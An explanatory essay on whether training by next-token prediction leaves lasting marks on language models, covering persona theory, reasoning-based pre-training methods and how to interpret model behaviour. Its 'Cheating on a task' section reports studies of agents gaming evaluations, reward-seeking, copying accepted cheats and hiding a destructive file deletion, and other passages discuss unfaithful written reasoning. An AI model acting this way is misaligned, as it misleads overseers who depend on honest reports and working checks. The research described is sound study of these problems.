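Rewards alone can produce a capable system with nothing human in it. Networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without studying human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why rewards have not made chatbots equally unlike humans. Pre-training has already taught chatbots to simulate people pursuing many kinds of goals, and post-training mostly rewards replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person might write. Adapting an existing character is therefore the easiest way to earn the reward. They compare this to evolution, which made arms, wings and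 flippers by modifying the same set of bones.

This argument could be weaker for different tasks. Developers might train a model to interpret industrial sensors or genomic data, or to operate machinery in hundreds of factories at once. Human text contains few useful examples of how to do such work, so the network might have to develop a different kind of goal-directed behaviour.

Rewards could also affect how a network chooses between characters, as in the example of Alice and Bob. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. It could learn to try different personas and stay with whichever holds a particular user's attention. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

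New models also learn from text about earlier chatbots, so they can base the Assistant on those chatbots as well as on human professionals. Marks and colleagues think this could keep the persona theory useful even if the persona became less human.

Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice their theory becoming a worse guide to chatbots' behaviour in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This is their impression of their own theory, not a measurement. Meng and colleagues' finding that most token choices barely changed is compatible with that impression, but the version trained without a penalty for drift changed at more positions and also performed better. Companies that train for longer and with fewer constraints may therefore end up with models that differ more from the original text predictor.

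Marks and colleagues are also unsure what their theory implies about written reasoning. If a model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should stay readable, because people's written thoughts are. If it treats the reasoning only as a means of computing the reply, reinforcement learning could turn the text into a shorthand that nobody else can follow.

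## Which differences could be trained away and which would remain

If reinforcement learning turned a model's reasoning into a private shorthand, developers could probably train the model to write readable English again, but they could not change the fact that it first learned English by predicting text. Either might count as a "permanent" difference from people, depending on what "permanent" means.

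A model that began as a text predictor will always have begun as one, just as someone who learned French at forty will always have learned it at forty, even if they later pass for a native speaker. This history helps an observer tell the model from a human only if it still affects what the model does.

Such a trace is a disposition, and further training can change it. GPT-4's tendency to turn "owl" into "own" and its trouble with rare tasks were both dispositions. Most of the trouble with rare tasks had disappeared in o1, even though o1 was also first trained to predict text.

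Other differences come from how a system is stored and run, and they last as long as that stays the same. A company can copy a model's weights onto a thousand machines, which nobody can do with a brain, and training on human examples won't change that. A company could keep a single copy inside one robot, but that would be a decision about how to run the model, not how to train it.

### Changing what pre-training rewards

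In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token without writing any reasoning first. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a model reason in writing before each prediction. It received a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise. The model could already reason, and they trained it on hard-to-predict tokens from competition mathematics problems and solutions. On the hardest test tokens, its accuracy rose from 20.4% when it answered directly to 23.8% when it reasoned first. Before this training, reasoning first had reduced its accuracy to 1.4%.

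This removes one difference between models and people, who can stop and think about what comes next. But the model is still trained to predict the next token in the text. A model that reasons before each token has time to factor 8,633 before predicting 89, so the method strengthens the pressure that Yudkowsky described. It probably also moves the model's predictions further from those of a reader who spends a quarter of a second on each word.

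Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a written thought by how much it helps:

reward = log₂ p(next token | text so far, thought) − log₂ p(next token | text so far)

The second probability comes from a slightly older copy of the model that isn't given the thought. A thought scores 1 bit if it raises the probability of the right token from 0.25 to 0.5, and −1 bit if it lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.125.

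Hatamizadeh and colleagues contrast token-by-token prediction with human comprehension, in which people combine what they read with what they already know in parallel. Their method trains a model to write out a chain of words before predicting the next one. It raised a small model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after more ordinary pre-training on the same text. These scores don't measure how similar the model is to people, and writing out a chain of words before predicting is, if anything, less parallel than what the model did before.

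Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, object that both methods reward arguments for a single word when several would fit. In their example, a passage describes Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and staff all day. The passage stops at "Mary is a". The next word in the text is "nurse", which the model already preferred to "doctor", though both are reasonable. Training can then teach the model to argue that the passage implies "nurse".

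Suppose that passages like this one continue with "nurse" 50% of the time, "doctor" 30% and "therapist" 20%. Unless the model has memorised the passages, its ordinary pre-training loss is lowest when it gives exactly these probabilities. But if it gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and nothing otherwise, it does best by always answering "nurse", which earns 0.5 on average. Varying its answers in the true proportions would earn only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The pressure to settle on one word therefore comes from the reward for exact matches, not from next-token prediction itself.

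BOW trains a model to describe the range of plausible next words instead of arguing for one. A second model with fixed weights reads the description but not the passage, and the first model's reward is the probability that the second gives to the actual next word. A description that fits both "nurse" and "doctor" earns partial credit whichever follows.

This reward alone still favours naming one word, because a description that made the second model certain of "nurse" would again earn 0.5 on average. The full version, BOW-Reg, therefore subtracts a penalty. It compares the second model's probabilities after reading the description with those it gives after reading the passage itself, adds up the differences, and takes a tenth of the total. If the passage gives 50%, 30% and 20%, certainty about "nurse" differs by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. The penalty is 0.1, which leaves a reward of 0.40. A description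 that preserved the proportions would keep its 0.38, so naming one word would have almost no advantage. (The actual method also flattens the second model's probabilities, which this example ignores.)

Shen and colleagues tested two models on ambiguous references, where higher scores are better. They also asked the models to define words with several meanings in simple language, and counted how often a definition gave only one meaning, where lower scores are better:

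| Training | References, Qwen | References, Llama | One meaning, Qwen | One meaning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 14% | 48% | 28% |
| Reward for an exact match | 56% | 14% | 48% | 25% |
| Simplified version of RLP | 15% | 16% | 61% | 28% |
| BOW-Reg | 79% | 29% | 32% | 7% |

BOW-Reg did best on every measure, but the other results don't fit the simple account of narrowing. Rewarding exact matches improved Qwen's handling of references. The simplified version of RLP made Qwen worse on both tests, even though its logarithmic reward heavily penalizes confident errors.

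Oh and Linzen suspect that people's expectations are broader than a model's, and BOW might reduce that difference. But people don't always expect many different continuations. In a separate study of 150 passages, people compared descriptions written by four versions of Qwen. They chose BOW-Reg's as among the most comprehensive 83% of the time, but as among the closest to the continuation they expected only 41% of the time. The version without the penalty, which more readily named a particular word, was among the closest 81% of the time.

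Next-sentence prediction trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Maria let it out" could follow "The dog scratched at the door", but "Interest rates rose in March" probably wouldn't. In *Predicting the next sentence (not word) in large language models*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on both this task and word prediction, and another on word prediction alone. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, the first model matched human brain activity in several areas much better than the second.

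Since both models learned to predict words, this is better evidence about objectives than a comparison of unrelated finished models. But it doesn't show that the brain learns by judging pairs of sentences. Learning to summarize stories also improved brain alignment, so any task that makes a model track how sentences fit together may have a similar effect.

Some weaknesses may go away without a new training objective. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* suggested that language models might write incoherent long stories because their training focuses on predicting the next word. Later models write coherent long stories, although developers still pre-train them to predict the next token.

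### Limiting what a model remembers

Oh and Linzen want models for psychology that predict words as human readers do. The most obvious way to get them is to train on less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about 40% of which is transcribed speech to children or text written for them. The resulting models learn much of grammar, but nobody yet knows whether they also avoid the superhuman memory that makes models worse at predicting human reading times.

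Too little text could also make a model less like people, because a model's brain alignment rises early in training as its word prediction improves. Children learn from more than words. Most people know that bananas are yellow because they have seen bananas, so Oh and Linzen suggest that a humanlike model might need images, or extra text in their place.

Researchers could instead train a model on plenty of text and then remove from it facts that most readers don't know, such as where Elvis was born. They could also flatten its predictions by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T set to 2, probabilities of 0.9 for "Tupelo" and 0.1 for "Memphis" become 0.75 and 0.25. Flattening improves the fit to human data, but the model still contains the fact and only gives the right answer a lower probability.

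Short-term memory needs a different remedy, because a transformer keeps a record of every earlier token. Oh and Linzen recommend returning to recurrent networks, an older type that must compress everything it has read into a fixed amount of space. Such a network would probably lose the exact wording of earlier pages, as readers do. It could still have learned about Tupelo in training, so this change would not reduce its knowledge to that of a typical reader.

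In the interview *AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Patel estimates that the weights of one version of Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model's record of the text it is currently processing takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy, his guest, compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the record to working memory. On this comparison, people and models both have a vague long-term memory and a precise short-term one, but each holds far more in a model.

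### Learning from experience instead of from people

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to building AI by imitating people. AI researchers take his famous essay *The Bitter Lesson* to mean that they should prefer methods that keep improving as computers get faster, and many consider language models a good example. According to the summary in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), Sutton disagrees because human text will run out and carries human biases into the model. He thinks that even using it only to give reinforcement learning a head start could send the system in the wrong direction. AlphaZero, which was trained without human games of Go, beat AlphaGo, which started with them.

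Sutton wants systems that learn the way animals do, by acting and observing the results. Their rewards would include something like curiosity, and they would never stop learning. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents of this kind, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Current models are far from this ideal. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) points out that animals learn on many timescales. They get used to a noise in seconds, adjust a movement over hours and acquire knowledge over years, while evolution works over millennia. A language model goes through a long pre-training phase, then runs quickly with its weights fixed. Attempts to let models keep learning have damaged what they learned earlier, whereas people add new memories every day and consolidate them during sleep with little harm to the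 old ones.

A model can adapt within a conversation by using examples in the prompt or notes from earlier sessions. Karpathy thinks models lack something like sleep, a process that would turn the day's experience into changes in their weights, perhaps with a small set of separate weights for each user. Adding such a process is an engineering problem, and a model's start as a text predictor doesn't rule out a solution.

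Sutton's approach would make AI more like animals but could make it less like people. If Marks and colleagues are right, chatbots behave in humanlike ways because they learned from human text to simulate people. A system that had learned only from its own experience would not have learned to do this. It might learn the way a squirrel does and be much harder for people to understand than a chatbot.

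Karpathy doubts that anyone can build an animal-like system from scratch. He considers AlphaZero's success at Go weak evidence that it's possible, because Go is simple and closed compared with the real world. Animals don't start from scratch either, because evolution has prepared their brains in advance. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it could never do by trying muscle movements at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pre-train models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point from which reinforcement learning can work.

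He calls the resulting systems ghosts and describes two possible futures for them. Further training might make them steadily more like animals, in which case the present difference comes from where they started. Or they might move further away and end up "permanently different", as aeroplanes remain different from birds although both fly. The second future is a prediction about what developers will do, and doesn't imply that training could never remove the difference.

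Karpathy also gives reasons why models might remain unlike humans. He describes himself as an engineer who wants to build useful things, and doubts that copying the human brain is the right goal. In *The space of minds*, he adds that "commercial evolution" now shapes models more than biological evolution does, because companies keep whatever solves users' problems or wins their approval. Yet he told Patel that developers should make models somewhat more animal-like, and that AI would converge on a cognitive architecture similar to the brain's. As one example of this convergence, he cited a recent method that lets a model attend to selected parts of a long text, which he thinks people also do.

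### Limits that people have and machines don't

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) makes the best general case for a lasting difference. He argues that much of human intelligence is a response to limited time, computation and communication.

People have limited time to learn because they die, and because they must learn some things quickly to survive. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not live to see them all. People therefore need strong built-in expectations that let them learn from a few examples, whereas a developer who wants a better model can often collect more data.

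Each person also has only one brain, so people break hard problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves and use intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer with a table of the shortest solutions never needs more than 20 moves, but its moves don't follow a plan that a person could summarize in a booklet.

Griffiths describes the choice of how much to think as finding the computation that maximises

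expected value of the result − cost of the computation

Suppose checking an answer worth 10 points raises the chance it is right from 90% to 95%. The check adds half a point on average, so a tired person should skip it if the effort feels worse than losing half a point. A machine that loses almost nothing by checking should check. This may partly explain why people gave up on difficult ARC puzzles while reasoning models kept writing.

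Finally, people can't copy what they know into another brain. Griffiths traces teaching, language and much of culture to this limit. If a tiger eats a person, whatever that person learned but didn't pass on is lost, whereas if it destroys a robot that has already uploaded its data, every other robot can still learn from the encounter.

These are differences in the conditions under which people and machines exist, so changing the pre-training objective wouldn't remove them. But they last only as long as those conditions do. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. It would have to learn from limited data, use little computation and make its own decisions, so we might expect it to develop some of the same traits as people.

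But a machine can have a trait that its own limits never forced it to develop. Language models learned from text written by people with short lives and one brain each. They can teach and break problems into steps because that text is full of lessons and worked solutions. Models also have limits of their own. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token, which is one reason a model counting ones in a string does better if it writes out the steps. Griffiths's argument is therefore better at explaining why people needed these traits than at predicting which traits a language model will lack.

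### Comparing how efficiently people and models learn

Language models seem clearly different from humans in how much data they need. Griffiths calculated in 2020 that reading all of GPT-3's training text aloud, at 150 words a minute without a break, would take more than 5,000 years. At the same rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 190,000 years, counting each token as a word. Children learn to talk in a few years, so by this measure they are far better learners.

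The comparison assumes that pre-training corresponds to a childhood. Griffiths also suggests that evolution gives people the equivalent of pre-training on a much larger dataset. If so, a fair comparison would count the experience of all our ancestors.

Research on metalearning, or learning to learn, shows how an earlier stage can make a later one faster. Suppose that learning a task means setting one number, which should be 4 for some tasks and 6 for others, and that one lesson moves a learner's number halfway to the right value. After the lesson, a learner that started at 0 is wrong by 2 or 3, while one that started at 5 is wrong by only 0.5. The two differ only in where they started, though someone who saw only the lesson would think the second had a much better method. An outer loop that tries many tasks can find the better starting point, as evolution may have done for people.

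Patel objected in the interview that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore pass on a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, whereas pre-training gives a model a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy agreed that evolution must involve extraordinary compression, but replied that pre-training fills the model with facts and, separately, develops general abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He considers the abilities the important part.

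The right comparison for pre-training depends on what the system is learning. Nobody inherits the English word for a spoon or the name of Elvis's birthplace, so for words and facts it is reasonable to compare pre-training with one person's life. The comparison should include evolution when the question is why children learn grammar quickly or how a newborn animal can run. Even with evolution included, counting words leaves out everything a child sees and touches.

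Researchers could separately test how efficiently a model learns after pre-training. They could give people and a finished model the same few hundred sentences of an invented language, then compare how well they use it. A model that did as well as people would have the same learning ability for that task, even though it acquired that ability from trillions of tokens.

### What developers have reason to change

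A remedy that works in a psychology laboratory may never be used in commercial chatbots. Oh and Linzen note that superhuman prediction is harmless and "even desirable" in many applications. A lawyer who gives a chatbot a 300-page contract wants it to remember a clause on page 12, even if a human reader might forget it. Similarly, few users want a chatbot that doesn't know the answer in the Elvis example.

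Karpathy gives one reason developers might reduce a model's memory anyway. He told Patel that people's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, while models get distracted by everything they remember. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core", perhaps with only a billion weights, that can reason and recognize when it needs to look something up. The core might be more humanlike, but a product that could look up facts in a second would still supply far more of them than a person could from memory.

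Developers also have little reason to make models' answers as varied as people's. Karpathy complained in the same interview that ChatGPT seemed to tell only about three jokes. He suggested that the companies hadn't fixed this because most of the tasks they care about don't require variety. That could make developers reluctant to adopt a method such as BOW unless it also improved reasoning. The main exception he sees is when models write training data for other models, because too little variety in that data makes the next model worse.

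Continual learning has a much clearer commercial value. In October 2025, Karpathy said AI agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern, partly because they wouldn't remember what they were told. A company that solved this problem would make its models more like people in that respect, but would have no reason to make them forget a contract as a person might.

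## How to read a model's behaviour in the light of its training

The three views suggest different explanations for the same behaviour. If the training objective has a lasting effect, a model should tend to do what was common in its training text or what was rewarded during training. If a model simulates human characters, its behaviour should fit one of them, and it should also do other things that character would do. If the objective reveals little about how a model thinks, neither expectation is safe, and an observer has to investigate how the model produces the behaviour.

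| Behaviour | A mark of the objective | A humanlike character | An unknown method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on an easy question | A familiar answer displaced the right one | The character would make this mistake | Some step of the method failed |
| Report of a feeling | People often write such words in this situation | The character would feel this way | The words may or may not reflect an internal state |
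| Written reasoning | Imitation of worked solutions | The character's thoughts | Text that helps the computation, whatever it means |
| Cheating on a task | Cheating used to earn rewards | The character is dishonest | The model may have misread the rules |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a network might simulate a careless character because careless replies were common in similar text. But the explanations predict different results when the conditions change, so an observer can often test them.

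### An error on an easy question

In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Suppose someone removes the crash and states plainly that the surgeon is the boy's father, but a chatbot asked who the surgeon is still answers "his mother".

A person who gave this answer after reading carefully would seem not to have understood the question. McCoy and colleagues' experiments on probability suggest that a chatbot may instead have given the riddle's usual ending, rather than the right answer, because that ending is so common in text. The observer can test this with an unfamiliar story of the same form, such as "A plumber, who is the girl's uncle, won't charge her because she is his niece. Who is the plumber?"

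If the chatbot is right about the plumber and wrong only about the surgeon, it can follow a stated relationship, and the famous riddle interfered with its answer about the surgeon. If it is wrong about both, a lack of understanding becomes more plausible. The observer should also vary the task, for example by asking for the plumber's relationship spelled backwards. If the chatbot fails only then, it has trouble with spelling backwards rather than with family relationships. The observer should try each version many times with different names and jobs, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

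Correct answers also need to be interpreted in light of the model's training. A chatbot that solves the original surgeon riddle may have worked out the answer, or it may just have seen the solution many times in its training data.

People who know the riddle might also say "his mother" if they read too quickly, so the error could be a humanlike lapse. To test this, the observer could warn both people and the chatbot that someone has altered the riddle. Most people would then reread it and notice the word "father". If the chatbot also noticed the change, its error would look more like inattention. If it kept answering "his mother", the comparison with a hasty reader would be much less convincing.

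### A report of a feeling

When a user insults a chatbot and it replies that the remark was hurtful, the reply is evidence of a feeling only if it is likelier with the feeling than without it:

strength of the evidence = P(report | feeling) / P(report | no feeling)

People often write that insults hurt, so a model trained on human text is likely to say so whether or not it has feelings. Suppose a model with feelings would give this reply 90% of the time and one without them 85% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so someone who had put the chance of a feeling at 10% should raise it only to about 10.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the reply alone can't show whether a model has feelings if the model would probably give it either way.

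A model's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence than a claim to have them, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it has them.

Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's position on Claude in *Claude's Constitution*. They call Claude "humanlike in many ways" but describe sophisticated AIs as "a genuinely new kind of entity". They leave open whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, and they doubt that its introspective reports are accurate. They still use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, both because they expect a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts by default and because they think it may be good to encourage some humanlike qualities.

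Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, so if Claude writes that nobody knows whether it is conscious, it may be repeating the document. The answer may well be correct, but Claude didn't necessarily reach it by examining itself.

Researchers could get better evidence by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports change to match. For example, they might strengthen a feature associated with fear during a conversation on a neutral subject, then ask the model whether anything is different. If the model only began using frightened words, that would not be a report on its state, because the feature could have directly made those words more likely. A correct "yes" before the model had written anything about fear would be more informative, provided it answered "no" when the researchers had changed nothing.

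Even then, the experiment would show that the model can detect some of its own internal states, not that it feels them. An observer can still use a model's reports without knowing whether it feels anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon worse when it expressed panic, so a user who saw similar words during a long task would have good reason to check the work.

### Whether written reasoning does the work

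A reasoning model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer, though readers naturally assume they do. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in Quanta Magazine in July 2026, described several reasons to doubt this assumption. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that writing out steps does improve results, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and a lot of it can be removed without harm.

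Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another of the laboratory's models, trained only on correct reasoning, sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions.

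Kambhampati's explanation is close to the view that training on prediction has a lasting effect. He thinks a model retrieves something roughly suitable from its training, and that writing out steps makes useful text more likely to come up, much as mumbling can help a person remember something. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told the magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and that some earlier negative results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

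OpenAI's model had by then solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. That success is strong evidence that the whole process works, but it doesn't show which sentences of the model's reasoning contributed. Outsiders can't examine the original reasoning because OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead. The evidence behind the doubts is also limited. Researchers on both sides told Quanta that results from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones, and the experiment with dots shows only that reasoning text can work without being meaningful.

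A simple test of whether a model uses its written steps is to alter one and see whether the answer changes. To convert 328°C to Fahrenheit, a model might write that 328 × 9/5 is 590.4, then add 32 and answer 622.4. A researcher could change 590.4 to 580.4 and let the model continue. If it answers 612.4, it used the written number. If it answers 622.4 without comment, it probably got the answer another way. If it points out the mistake and answers 622.4, it evidently still used the step.

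The effect of removing a step is harder to interpret, because when a solution contains both a calculation and a check, deleting either one may change nothing even though the model would have failed if both were deleted. In the study of open models, removing half of the steps also did little harm, which partly addresses this problem.

Researchers can also replace all of the model's written reasoning in different ways and compare the results. If the model uses the meaning of its reasoning, rewording each step should do little harm, while changing the content should do a lot. If the words only help it to retrieve suitable text, wrong steps on the right subject should work almost as well as correct ones. If it needs only the extra computation that each token brings, a string of dots should be enough. The result could easily differ between tasks, so a model that used its reasoning to convert temperatures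 might still explain a moral judgement with reasoning that had no effect on the judgement.

### Cheating on a task

In one safety test, an AI agent had to free up storage space shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the security company Gray Swan counts this as cheating. The agent may have learned that only the amount of free space would affect its score. It may have been playing a careless or dishonest worker, or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to delete.

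Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

All these models learned to predict text, so text prediction alone can't explain why some cheat so much more than others. Differences in capability don't seem to explain it either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, but cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The institute concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

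We can't tell from the rates which of the three explanations is right. Each rate is an average over scenarios, so a model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, perhaps because it misread that scenario's rules. It would also score 4% if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, which would suggest a general tendency to cheat. The averages are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

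A low rate of cheating doesn't rule out reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. If its developers had penalised cheating, a reward-seeking model would avoid it wherever it expected a grader to notice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told from the score which of the two it had learned.

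Researchers can test whether a model has misunderstood the rules by making them clearer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under it, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

Misunderstanding could explain that fall, but so could reward-seeking, because the warning also made cheating less likely to be rewarded. Giving some models only the clearer rules and others only the warning would separate the two explanations. The cheating that remained is harder to explain as misunderstanding. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the internet to probing the test software. Four models cheated more when told not to, perhaps because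 the instructions added the idea of cheating to the text the models were continuing.

Asking the models about their cheating is of limited help. In AISI's experiments, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. But in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. Those runs are evidence against misunderstanding, but only as far as the written reasoning is reliable.

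In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents saw of one another's work. In experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of what the model had seen.

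Some of Vaid's experiments changed only the label on the cheat. An agent interested only in reward should copy an accepted cheat and avoid a rejected one, whereas an agent that continues whatever pattern is in front of it should copy both. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Most also copied one labelled as rejected, but only 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Acceptance evidently mattered, as reward-seeking predicts, but many agents copied a method that had just failed to earn acceptance, which looks more like imitation. (They may also have hoped to get away with it.)

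If a model's dishonesty comes from a dishonest persona, it should spread to situations where the model has no score to gain. This happened in Anthropic's experiments with models that learned to cheat, and the spread stopped when the training prompts permitted the cheating. But The Decoder reports that one model seemed aligned in ordinary chats while remaining misaligned when programming. A thoroughly dishonest character should have lied in both. The network may instead have learned to simulate different characters in different settings, so researchers need to look for dishonesty in more than one setting.

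Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs. In a test of this kind, researchers might train one copy of a model on documents describing graders who like very short answers, and another on documents describing graders who like long ones. A reward-seeking model should adjust the length of its answers to match. A model with a dishonest character would have no particular reason to, since neither length is dishonest, though one with an eager-to-please character might.

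The cause of the behaviour matters most to whoever has to correct it. If the model misunderstood its rules, clearer ones should help, but they may only teach a reward-seeking model which tricks to avoid. Changing the reward should help with reward-seeking, and training on character might help with a dishonest persona. A company deciding whether to give the agent access to its payroll has less need to know the cause, because any of the three could lose the company money.

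### Why "it only predicts tokens" is not a refutation

Next-token prediction may explain how a model produces a pattern of behaviour, but it does not show that the pattern is absent. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, uses a thermostat to answer people who sometimes dismiss results like these because a language model only predicts tokens. A thermostat responds to temperature because a strip of metal bends, and knowing this does not make its response any less real or regular.

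In Mao's experiment, three small open models used a tool that failed at rates ranging from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations lengthened to an average of 28.4 words as the failure rate fell to 1 in 20, then shortened to 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Someone who knew only that the models predicted tokens could not have worked out these numbers.

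The reply rebuts the claim that a behavioural finding is empty, but Mao also argues that the experiment tested a strong version of the objection, in which a model would write equally plausible text whatever the failure rate. Few people who understand next-token prediction would expect this, since the prediction depends on the preceding text. A sensible critic would expect models to respond to the failure rate, perhaps because people write differently about rare and common failures. The experiment is also less decisive than the comparison with a thermostat suggests, because Mao couldn't statistically confirm the shape of the curve and reports 18 significance tests without correcting for their number.

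Token prediction is more useful as a competing explanation of a particular result. Llama 3.1, one of the models, often gave a confidence score without being asked. In some sessions the score fell from 100 to 90 to 80 and on down to 0. This could reflect falling confidence in the tool, but a text predictor given 100, 90 and 80 should also predict 70 next. The decline didn't appear when Mao mixed real trials with artificial ones, which Mao considers more consistent with the model continuing its own pattern than with updating a belief.

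So the objection can defeat a psychological interpretation by yielding a prediction that turns out to be right. In this case the scores did fall, and the dispute is about whether "losing confidence" describes this well.

### What a fair comparison with people requires

Most claims that a model is or isn't humanlike are based on comparing it with an imagined person. A fair comparison needs real people doing the same task, and a measure of how much they differ from one another. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. Many of the tasks, such as judging who was most to blame for an accident, had no correct answer.

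The researchers wrote each experiment in a standard format, and a program turned it into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both received closely matching instructions, material and answer options. Fifty models answered every question ten times. The researchers measured the match with R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's. It is 1 if the two sets of averages have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none.

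People don't agree perfectly, so 1 is not a realistic target. Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and measured how well one half matched the other, adjusting for the smaller size of the halves. The best models fell well short of this standard:

| Material | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

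Larger models matched people better, as they did for sentence completions but not for reading times.

Wu and colleagues also tested several other explanations for the gap. If errors in the original data or the conversion had caused it, new participants should have differed from the original ones too. But when 521 new people repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini could identify the source paper from the experimental materials in about 17% of cases, but this made no significant difference to how well it matched people. The gap also didn't seem to arise because Gemini was better than people at the tasks. On the 11 experiments with accuracy scores, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini matched people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

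The human standard is demanding because it compares one group's average with another's. Averaging removes personal quirks, so an individual's answers would also fall short of the standard. The study therefore shows that models don't reproduce the typical human judgement, but not that they differ from it more than a randomly chosen person does.

Averages can also hide how much answers vary. A model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give nearly the same answer, while a group of people gives many. Wu and colleagues compared the full range of answers by having each model state what share of responses each option should get. A model that does this well may be good at predicting how people answer without answering like any of them, so researchers should report the two abilities separately.

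Giving a person and a model the same instructions doesn't put them in the same situation. In Mao's experiment, the models were told not to check the tool's output themselves, and they had no memory of earlier sessions. A person in a laboratory could ask what was going on, secretly check a result, or leave. They would also remember earlier failures and might stop trusting the tool. Mao therefore avoids drawing conclusions about how people would behave. To draw them, a researcher would have to impose the same restrictions on people or lift them for the models.

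### The costs of reading too much or too little into a model

People who see a model as more human than it is mainly risk misplacing their trust. For example, they may assume that a model that behaves well in chats will also behave well when it writes programs. Fluent language makes such mistakes easy because people respond to it by treating its source as human, as Mitchell told Quanta.

Technical vocabulary can mislead researchers too. In 1976, according to Quanta, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He recommended a name such as "G0034", so that they would have to demonstrate that the program understood something. Mao prefers to keep words such as "confidence" and define each as a measurement, in this case a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes in a particular place. Replacing the word would make the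 results harder to read without changing any claim. This works as long as the definition stays with the word, but a headline that an AI "lost confidence" would probably leave out the definition.

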